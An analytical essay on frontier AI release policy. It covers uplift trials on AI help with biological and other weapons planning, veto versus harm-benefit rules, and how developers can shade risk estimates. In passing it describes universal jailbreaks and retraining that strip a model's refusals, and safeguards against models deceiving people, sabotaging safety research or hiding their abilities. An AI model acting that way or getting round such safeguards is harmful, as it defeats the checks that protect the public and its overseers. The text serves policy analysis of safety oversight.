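An uplift trial measures risk more directly than an evaluation of the model alone because it tests how well people perform with the model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests where the groups could be compared. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so more skilled users might have got more out of them.

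The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers a harder task, writing laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with the internet group, with a range of 2.8 to 7.9. Because these are odds rather than probabilities, a 10% success rate in the internet group, for example, would correspond to about 34% in the AI group, which is 3.4 times as high.

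Developers have published few trials of their own, and most are small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon.

In 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 mistakes on average, significantly fewer than the six people with only the internet. But Anthropic had decided that only an average below 1.8 would be notable, and even the best protocol contained two mistakes.

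Ten people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical mistakes, while ten using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours, which may explain the difference. In groups this small, a few unusually good biologists could also explain it.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial for Amazon. More than 500 people with limited scientific training planned fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model from the start, and others had only a search engine. A third group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help on a second day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

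Gupta and colleagues had set a rule for interpreting the grades. The model had to raise a score by at least 10% of the scale, and the difference had to be statistically significant, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. Amazon then trained the model on examples of the dangerous requests and updated its content filters, and the model passed a retest.

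Whether a model passes such a trial depends on the limit chosen as well as the data. A model that adds 15 points on a 100-point scale would exceed Amazon's limit but not the 25-point limit that Raman and colleagues propose.

### Work in a laboratory

Participants in these trials only wrote or answered questions. In the Active Site trial, novices worked in a real laboratory, and those with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those without it.

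That result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that only nine people finished, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters to more than doubling them. At the observed completion rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success.

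Other results suggest that AI helped a little. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis planned after the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect therefore looks unlikely for those models, but they could still have doubled the chance of success.

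The newest work on why the effect was so small is *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original records suggested that 56 people with AI had requested the right pieces but only 12 had completed the task, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The reanalysis team read the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

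Bad advice from the models was part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect a new trial could find more uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that inexperience is a weak defence against misuse anyway, because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. Both points are reasons to repeat the trial, but they don't establish what it would find.

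### From trials to real attacks

Even a successful laboratory trial would cover only part of an attack. The trial by Hong and colleagues was easier than an attack because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and a list of available materials, whereas an attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention. The participants also worked on separate tasks and never had to take one virus through the whole process.

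Other trial conditions make the task harder than it would be for a real attacker. The novices could not study outside their daily four-hour sessions or ask anyone for help, while an attacker could spend years on the project and use better models. An attacker may also have scientific training. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The Active Site and Amazon trials excluded people with that much training.

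Anthropic separately tests how much its models help experts, but it uses very few experts. Anthropic reports that when three chemistry experts assessed Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and the third gave it zero out of four. With a panel of three, the result depends heavily on whom the company invites.

No trial can measure how many people will attempt an attack, so evidence from trials suits a veto based on capability better than it suits net balancing.

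### Estimates of benefits

Published estimates of benefits are scarcer and cruder. The figure of $25 billion a year for open models covers a whole market, and most individual releases have no comparable estimate.

One of Anthropic's safety exercises comes close to measuring a benefit. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, averaging 72.5. If 16 hours counts as two working days, the teams worked about 36 times as fast by the average estimate. But no team tried the task without AI, and nobody has tested the plans on a crop.

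The exercise also measured the danger that the model might replace the scarce experts needed to make new weapons. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, which Anthropic called the strongest single sign of this danger. When the company repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the teams with specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

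The same skill can therefore count as both a benefit and a risk. Researchers use the word "uplift" for both, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises this because readers can't tell whether a study measured a benefit or a harm. Data from real customers only partly solve the problem. Anthropic says it is often difficult to distinguish beneficial from harmful biological uses of Fable 5.

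Errors also multiply. Suppose a developer estimates a benefit by multiplying the number of users, the time each one saves and the value of that time. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27. Independent errors partly cancel, but a typical error would still be a factor of about 7:

3^√3 ≈ 6.7

This matters a great deal for the hypothetical Model A, which has benefits of 120 and harms of 50, but it wouldn't matter for a model whose benefits were 1,000 times its harms.

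### The cost of a wrong verdict

A test doesn't have to be perfect for a veto to be worthwhile. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are over the limit, and a test catches 80% of those 10 and clears 90% of the other 90. It blocks 17 models, 8 correctly and 9 wrongly, and misses 2 dangerous ones.

Let a wrongful block cost 1 and a missed danger cost k. Releasing every model costs 10k, while using the test costs 2k + 9. The test is better if

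10k > 2k + 9, or k > 1.125

A missed danger therefore has to be only slightly worse than a wrongful block for the test to be worth using. A stricter test might catch 95% of the dangerous models and clear 70% of the others. On average, it would catch 1.5 more dangerous models but wrongly block 18 more safe ones, which is worthwhile only if a missed danger is more than 12 times as bad as a wrongful block. Blocking everything is better than using the stricter test only if a missed danger is more than 126 times as bad.

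| Rule | Dangers missed | Wrongly blocked | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 5 | Cost if k = 50 | Cost if k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release all | 10 | 0 | **10** | 50 | 500 | 2,000 |
| First test | 2 | 9 | 11 | **19** | 109 | 409 |
| Stricter test | 0.5 | 27 | 27.5 | 29.5 | **52** | 127 |
| Block all | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | **90** |

Choosing k requires comparing harms with benefits, but a rough estimate is enough. Of these four rules, the first test is best for any k between 1.125 and 12, and the stricter test is best for any k between 12 and 126.

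The result is more sensitive to how common dangerous models are. If only 1 model in 100 is over the limit, then for every 100 models tested, the first test catches 0.8 dangerous ones on average and wrongly blocks 9.9 safe ones. Using the test is then better than releasing everything only if k is above about 12.4.

Developers can make a test stricter by leaving a larger safety margin. Suppose the limit is 25 points of uplift, a trial could understate the true figure by 8, and better techniques might add another 5 after release. A cautious developer would block any model that scores above 12. A larger trial would allow a smaller margin, but halving the statistical error takes about four times as many participants, or about 600 for the Active Site trial.

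Anthropic leaves a safety margin but doesn't quantify it. It treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help novices make known weapons, although it isn't sure of this. It also judged the model to be below the threshold for new weapons but kept extra biology safeguards on it, as it did with Mythos 5.

Publishing the weights raises k, because the developer can't recall a dangerous model but may still be able to offer a wrongly blocked one through an API. Open weights therefore call for a larger margin.

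### Adding up risks across domains

A test for each domain still leaves open how much risk the model poses overall. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

R = w₁p₁s₁ + w₂p₂s₂ + … + wₙpₙsₙ

For each domain, p is the probability of a harmful event, s is its severity, and w is a weight. If every weight is 1, R is the ordinary expected harm. A regulator who thinks mass death is worse than the same total of smaller losses can give biology a higher weight, though no experiment can determine the right one. With a weight of 3 on biology, Model A's harm rises from 50 to 130, which exceeds its benefits of 120, so net balancing would block it.

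Separate limits avoid this choice but, as with Model B, can miss many moderate risks. Suppose a model creates a 5% yearly chance of a serious incident in each of eight domains, and the limit in each is 6%. The model passes everywhere. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident in a year is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

A sum has the opposite weakness, because it can hide one extreme risk from a regulator who sees only the total. A model with a harm of 12 in each of eight domains has a total of 96, and so does a model with a harm of 89 in one domain and 1 in each of the other seven. Squaring each harm before adding gives 1,152 for the first and 7,928 for the second. This gives extreme risks more weight, as the Dutch limit on nuclear accidents does, but it also builds in a judgment about how much worse they are.

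The 34% figure would be wrong if the risks were linked. Suppose a biological attack and a cyberattack each have a 10% chance of happening, and each would do $100 billion of damage alone. Adding their expected harms gives $20 billion. But if they happened together, hospitals might lose their computers during an epidemic, and the damage might reach $500 billion. The total expected harm is then $23 billion if the attacks are independent and $50 billion if they always happen together.

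AI risks in different domains may well be linked, because one universal jailbreak could bypass a model's safeguards in several domains at once. With open weights, retraining can remove a model's refusals on every subject, as OpenAI's testers did with gpt-oss. Anyone who treats the risks as independent may therefore underestimate the chance of several disasters happening together.

The "globally at least equivalent" principle would let a developer offset one risk against another. If a new model added 5 units of biological harm but helped defenders cut cyber harm by 6, total harm would fall by 1, and the trade would be acceptable. A veto would still block the model if the extra 5 units pushed biological harm over its limit. Offsetting the two figures also means treating them as equally reliable. An uncertain reduction of 6 is a poor trade for a well-established increase of 5, especially if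 the people who face the extra harm aren't the ones who benefit.

### Results that would favour each rule

A new laboratory trial with 2026 models could change the argument more than any other evidence. If the models that improve written plans most also help novices most in the laboratory, developers could use the cheaper written test and trust a veto based on it. If novices still gained little while scores on written tests kept rising, the veto would increasingly block models that pose little extra danger, which would strengthen the case for weighing each model's benefits.

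The case for net balancing would also be stronger if developers could forecast benefits accurately. They could test this by publishing an estimate before each hosted release and comparing it with what users had gained a year later. If independent teams usually came within a factor of two of the right answer, an estimate of 120 in benefits against 50 in harms would be good evidence that the benefits were larger, but with errors of a factor of 7 it is only weak evidence.

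A limit-then-weigh rule would fit if tests reliably identified the most dangerous models and benefit estimates were good enough to compare the rest. If attacks on safeguards usually unlocked dangerous capabilities in several domains at once, regulators would also have reason to limit total risk, as the EU's Code does.

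## How each rule can be bent by a developer that wants to release

The company that tests a model usually also wants to release it, which pushes measurement errors towards favouring release, whereas random errors would fall on both sides. Supporters of a veto argue that a developer allowed to weigh benefits will always find enough of them to justify release. Supporters of net balancing answer that a fixed limit gives a developer a reason to hide how dangerous its model is.

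Either rule can be bent without anyone lying. Someone who hopes a model will pass may stop testing after a reassuring result but keep going after a worrying one. People who engage in this kind of motivated reasoning usually believe their own conclusions. Koessler and colleagues think a limit set in advance can stop a company from deciding afterwards that its risk is acceptable. But they warn that the same limit creates an incentive to produce "artificially low risk estimates", and that uncertainty about the true figure makes such estimates look plausible.

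### Getting a model past a veto

A developer whose model is over the limit can still release it by lowering the measured risk. The easiest way is to test weakly, for instance by giving the model one attempt at a task that an attacker could try a hundred times. The developer can also interpret the limit narrowly or overstate how well its safeguards work. If the model still fails, the developer can rewrite the limit.

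The measured risk also falls if the developer removes the dangerous capability or builds better safeguards. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of the rewrite of Anthropic's framework, describes both kinds of response. Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak on chemical and biological weapons. Largely because of the policy, researchers prioritized the classifiers that block such requests. Many teams with other priorities had to help deploy them, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

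By contrast, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the policy's next set of requirements in time without something like a pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result. This is the testimony of one person who had argued for dropping the pause, but few people have seen such decisions as closely.

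Karnofsky concludes that a public safety goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. If he is right, a veto puts more pressure on the testing of open-weight models than of hosted ones. Few safeguards survive retraining, so a company that admits its model is dangerous may have to give up releasing the weights, and it would lose far less by interpreting the test results generously.

### Getting a model past net balancing

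Under net balancing, a developer can also overstate the benefits. It might count every expected user, assume that each saves an hour a day, and ignore that most of them could have used another model. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns that companies often test narrow tasks and then claim broad abilities such as "reasoning". A benefit estimate based on the broad claim would be too high even if every test score were accurate, and outsiders might not discover the error for years.

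A developer also has less reason to reduce a risk that the benefits already outweigh. Suppose a model has a harm of 60 and benefits of 100. A safeguard could halve the harm, but it would cost the developer money, and the model would pass without it. A veto with a limit of 30 would force the developer to add the safeguard. Full net balancing compares every available policy, so it would favour the safer version if the safeguard were worth its cost. But a developer that only checks whether benefits exceed harms can release the original model, with its net benefit of 40. A veto has a similar weakness below its limit, because a developer gains nothing under the rule by cutting a harm of 28 to 10.

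The advantage of net balancing is that a developer can admit the harm of 60 and still release the model. Karnofsky expects Anthropic's new Risk Reports to be more honest because a worrying conclusion no longer triggers a pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the new policy but agrees that reports are more likely to be honest if they can't block a release. He objects that a company which only has to convince itself that a model is safe can always do so if the release matters enough.

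The incentive to report harm honestly also weakens as the harm approaches the benefits. If the benefits are 100, a developer that believes its model's harm is 105 has the same reason to report 95 as a developer just over a veto limit has to report a pass.

### How much shading each rule requires

Shading means reporting a figure somewhat more favourable than the evidence supports. Suppose the veto limit is 30 and a model's benefits are 100, on the same scale as its harms. The table shows how much a developer would have to understate the harm to bring it down to the veto limit or to the level of the benefits.

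| True harm | Understatement needed under the veto | Understatement needed under net balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | None | None |
| 33 | 9% | None |
| 60 | 50% | None |
| 110 | 73% | 9% |
| 150 | 80% | 33% |

A developer would have to understate a harm of 150 by a factor of five to get past the veto, but only by a third to get past net balancing. If the harm is 33, understating it by about 10% is enough to get past the veto, and net balancing allows release without any understatement. A veto therefore becomes harder to bend as the harm rises further above the limit.

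Net balancing is also easy to bend near its dividing line, but the models wrongly released there are more dangerous. A developer that understates every harm by 10% can get a model with a true harm of 33 past the veto, and one with a true harm of 111 past net balancing.

The developer can also shade both the harm and the benefit estimates. For the model with a harm of 150, understating the harm by 18% and overstating the benefits by 23% is enough. An honest benefit estimate could easily be wrong by much more than 23%, so nobody could prove the error was deliberate.

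A safety margin protects a veto against small understatements of harm. If the working limit is 24, a developer that understates harm by 10% can release a model with a true harm of up to about 27, still below the real limit of 30. The margin works only if someone other than the developer sets it, or if the developer sets it early and doesn't change it.

Even when a model is far above the limit, a veto is also easier to bend if the harm can't be measured precisely. The top of Righetti's 90% range for deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks was about 250 times the bottom, so a company could divide his central estimate by five and still be well within the range. A limit on estimated deaths therefore offers much less protection than the table suggests. A limit on what the model can do is harder to bend, if the tests are good.

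### Weak tests

The way a company runs a test can greatly change the score. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that when other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind gave a model a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, but got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow for several attempts.

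DeepMind's first score was almost five times too low by its own later method. A developer would have to understate the harm of the most harmful model in the table by about that much to get it past the veto. But a test score doesn't measure harm, and AI Lab Watch says it cherry-picked its examples. Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities even when tested properly. The examples do show that a large understatement doesn't require fraud, since nothing suggests that either company meant to mislead anyone, and DeepMind corrected its own figure.

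AI Lab Watch's main complaint is that companies rarely explain which results would change their minds. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI concluded that the model was close to but below its "High" threshold, and didn't explain how it decided. If a company sets a firm limit in its framework but no pass mark for its tests, it can decide what the scores mean after seeing them.

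### Narrow readings and unmet promises

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the high level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of skipping safeguards that its own framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

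OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy, so it had relied on proxy tests and expert judgment.

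OpenAI had some grounds for calling the wording ambiguous. A critical review of the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had also found it unclear whether the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. But a company that leaves a rule ambiguous until release day can pick the reading that allows it to release its model.

The same review accuses OpenAI of ignoring promises in its 2023 framework to have independent third parties audit its evaluations and to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. OpenAI later did such testing for gpt-oss. The reviewer calls the 2025 framework weaker on audits "but more honest", because it promises outside review only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

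Other companies have a mixed record too. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises dating from 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, so some low marks may reflect secrecy rather than neglect.

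The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approach a red line. One of its expert reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that had some form of conditional veto, because hardly any developer has tried to weigh all harms and benefits openly. It shows that companies can bend vetoes, but not that net balancing would be harder to bend. Weak tests would also lead a developer to underestimate the harms it weighs against the benefits.

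### Outside assessors

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the developer measure the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to use more assessors, from more varied backgrounds and from outside the company. Each assessor could also estimate only one part of the risk. For a biological attack, different people might assess how much a model helps with each step: conceiving the attack, then acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent.

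Splitting the work makes it hard for any one assessor to steer the total towards a chosen answer, but it doesn't remove a bias that they all share. Suppose the company multiplies the five estimates together. If each assessor shades by just 8%, the total falls by about a third:

1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%

That is enough to get the model with a harm of 150 past net balancing. To get it past the veto, the assessors would each have to shade their estimates by about 28%, which colleagues would be more likely to notice. The assessors therefore need to be independent of the company as well as of each other.

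The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether testers are free to publish what they find. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model, so readers can't tell a thorough outside test from a token one.

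Anthropic argues that it can't arrange broader outside review yet because no well-established organisations offer it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to be a customer. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the company's choice of reviewers, so the executives who decide on a release no longer have sole control over who checks their work.

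California is also trying to build a market for auditors. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that set criteria for independent verification organisations and require a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association warned that they would add to a patchwork of standards. The laws may increase the supply of auditors more than the number of audits, because SB 53, the state's main law on advanced models, does not require independent audits, as Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) points out.

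### Published reasoning

Companies could publish a pass mark before they run a test. Amazon's researchers set one for their trial on weapons planning. A company could still choose an easy test, but if it also describes the tools and number of attempts it allowed, other experts can judge whether the test was too easy.

Publishing the reasoning behind a release does less to stop a company from bending net balancing, because readers may be unable to check most of its assumptions about benefits even if it states them all. Mowshowitz also asks who decides whether a company has made the "strong argument" for safety that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Someone who trusts Anthropic to judge its own argument may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge theirs.

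Open weights make it easier to discover that a developer has understated a model's capabilities, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the developer's tests. Anthropic and the US government's testing centre both examined GLM-5.3 after Z.ai published it. Testing after release is too late to prevent the release of a dangerous model, so outside testers need access to the weights before the public gets them.

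### Limits set by regulators

In spring 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks and that a later version might reach the critical level. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where to put the threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. Food and drug companies don't have that freedom. Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society to help set and monitor the thresholds.

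If a regulator writes the limit, a developer can't loosen it as its models improve or settle an ambiguity in its own favour, but it can still run weak tests. Koessler and colleagues expect that regulators may have to make their own risk estimates to check a company's figures, which would take a lot of expertise. Regulators have some information that companies lack, such as intelligence about how many people want to carry out an attack and how capable they are.

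Governments also have their own interests. Mowshowitz warns that an arbitrary veto over releases could give officials limitless leverage over AI companies. The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic, which came without a published limit, shows why that worry is reasonable. A published limit with a defined test would restrict officials as well as developers.

Under net balancing, a regulator would need to check the benefits too. It could publish standard assumptions, such as the value of an hour saved and the share of users who would otherwise have used another model. Developers would then have less room to inflate the benefits, but they would still supply the forecasts of how many people will use the model and for what.

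### Penalties for misreporting

A fine deters misreporting only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. If a developer gains G from a misleading report, has a probability d of getting caught and would then pay a fine F, the fine deters it when

d × F > G

Suppose a misleading report brings a release forward by three months and earns the developer $50 million, and the chance of getting caught is 20%. To deter this, the fine would have to exceed $250 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed $250 million for any company with turnover above about $8.3 billion. Damage to the company's reputation adds to either penalty, but only if someone discovers the problem.

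California may not discover violations of its AI law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices while the government verifies their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify them, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these, since employees can see which tests a company decided not to run. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law protects people who report violations and requires an anonymous reporting channel.

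SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The exemption is fair to developers who make honest mistakes, but it may also protect motivated reasoning, because people who have persuaded themselves that a model is safe are acting in good faith.

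Penalties for false statements can discourage testing. A developer that runs a demanding test and finds a danger has to disclose it or risk a fine, while one that runs only an easy test can truthfully say it found nothing. Regulators could prevent this by also requiring a minimum standard of testing, such as several attempts at each task and, for open-weight models, fine-tuning by people who are trying to make the model dangerous. An inspector can check whether a company ran those tests, and doesn't have to prove what anyone there believed.

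## What should count when a rival has already released a similar model

A developer may accept, after thorough testing, that its model is over the limit and still want to release it because a rival has already released one that is just as dangerous. The third disagreement between the positions is whether the rival's release should matter. If the limit is fixed, the model stays blocked whatever other companies do, while if the limit moves with what is already available, the developer is responsible only for its model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already there.

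Net balancing compares the world with the release to the world without it, so its limit naturally moves when a rival releases a similar model. A veto's limit can be fixed or moving. Some companies have combined a veto with a competitor clause, which lets them relax the veto in response to a rival's release.

### OpenAI's four conditions

The competitor clause in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower the safeguards it requires in a risk domain if a rival develops or releases a system with a high or critical capability in that domain without comparable safeguards. The clause sets four conditions. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as confirming that the risk landscape "has actually changed". It must judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe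 harm". It must announce the adjustment publicly. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's clause on rival releases does cover critical capabilities, but it lets the company weaken its safeguards, not abandon them.

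The requirement to stay more protective prevents one kind of race. If a careless company's safeguards stop 50% of attacks, OpenAI can't drop below 50%, and neither can anyone else who copies the clause and cites that company. Only a company without such a clause can lower that floor. But the requirement compares only safeguards, not how dangerous the models are. Suppose the rival's model would give attackers 100 units of help without safeguards, and its safeguards block half, so 50 units get through. If OpenAI's model would give them 200 units and its safeguards block 60%, 80 units get through, even though OpenAI's safeguards are better. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this.

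The minimum level of safeguards is very low when the rival has published its weights. Attackers can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so nearly any filter on a hosted model is more protective. OpenAI would find it harder to justify publishing its own weights under the clause, since attackers could strip those safeguards too.

A rival's release can also influence OpenAI without the clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can consider other companies' models when it judges safeguards, and the four conditions don't apply to that judgment.

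OpenAI left the competitor clause out of its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework. But OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the clause apparently still stands.

### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar exception, quoted in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic could reconsider its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures, or was "on track to imminently pass" one. It would then keep more conservative safeguards than that developer and press for regulation. The exception didn't require the rival to have released anything, so two companies with this exception could each have cited the other's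 unfinished model.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with an appendix that sets out when Anthropic will be stricter because of its competitors.

| What Anthropic has strong evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has one or is about to | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it has a significant lead |
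| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add for similar effort or less | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for the case OpenAI's clause addresses, where at least one capable rival is careless. One such rival cancels the promise in the second row. If Anthropic had five competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of being careful enough, there would be a 33% chance that all five were.

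When a rival is careless, Anthropic can still release a model by arguing that its marginal risk is small. If it does so while industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is small, and OpenAI's clause contains no equivalent promise.

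The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines "highly capable" as crossing the threshold for automated AI research. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore trigger neither promise to delay, although Anthropic could still choose to pause.

### Meta's "net new" criterion

Meta makes the comparison earlier, when it decides which harms its framework covers. A catastrophic outcome counts only if it is "net new", meaning that people can't bring it about at the same scale or cost with existing tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta's previous framework counted other companies' frontier models as existing tools. On that reading, a rival's release could have removed an outcome from Meta's list without Meta announcing the change or meeting OpenAI's conditions.

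Meta now counts an outcome as net new if it couldn't be achieved with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". If a rival's model already enabled novices to make a virus, that outcome would still be net new, because novices couldn't achieve it without AI. OpenAI uses almost the same criterion and gives 2021 as an example of a comparison date. Meta gives no date, so advances outside AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment, could still stop an outcome from counting as net new.

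One part of Meta's framework still depends on what rivals have released. A model can be critical-risk if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta can't reduce that risk under its release plan. Once a rival's model enables the same scenario, Meta's model no longer meets that test. If it contributed substantially to the scenario, it would still be high-risk, and Meta would have to reduce the risk before deploying it. The rival's release would therefore mainly relax Meta's rules on further development.

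According to the forum, Google has a looser test, under which it may lower its security for a model that isn't meaningfully different from widely available ones, provided those models "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This is sensible to check, but attackers rarely reveal which model they used.

### The case for a moving limit

If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, withholding a new one prevents little harm. Attackers will use the available model, and everyone else will lose any benefits of the new one. The forum warns that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that a company may be unable to keep to such a standard alone. An Anthropic executive gave TIME this reason for dropping the company's pause, saying it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing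 ahead", Semafor reported.

A fixed limit can also go out of date for reasons unrelated to AI. If factories could make vaccines much faster, a limit on biological capabilities set in 2023 might be stricter than necessary.

The argument has to apply to benefits as well, because a developer that discounts only the harms existing models already cause will nearly always find a reason to release. The invented Model A's marginal biological harm was only 5, because existing models already accounted for the rest. But models that are nearly as good at biology probably provide many of the same benefits. If they already supply 110 of Model A's 120, its release adds only 10 in benefits. Its cyber harm of 10 would cancel that, and the biological harm would then make the release a net harm of 5.

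A second model can also add danger even if it is no better than the first. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the existing model gives correct help on each step with a probability of 70%. It gets an attacker through all five about 17% of the time:

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

Now a rival publishes a model that is equally good but makes different mistakes. If the errors are independent, at least one of the two models is right on 91% of the steps. An attacker who can recognise the right answer gets through all five about 62% of the time:

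0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62

This is an extreme case, because models trained on similar data probably share many mistakes, and a novice may not know which answer is right. But comparing the two models' scores would show no added risk. Meta says it may test how its models could be misused in combination with others, which is the right kind of test for this problem.

### How small steps add up

The main objection to a moving limit is the slippery slope that Raman and colleagues warned about, in which each release is used to justify the next. If a rule allows any model that adds less than 15% to the highest existing capability for harm, and each new model adds 10%, the rule allows every release while the capability for harm keeps growing.

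| Release | Capability for harm, starting from 100 | Added to the best existing model | Added to the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 121 | 10% | 21% |
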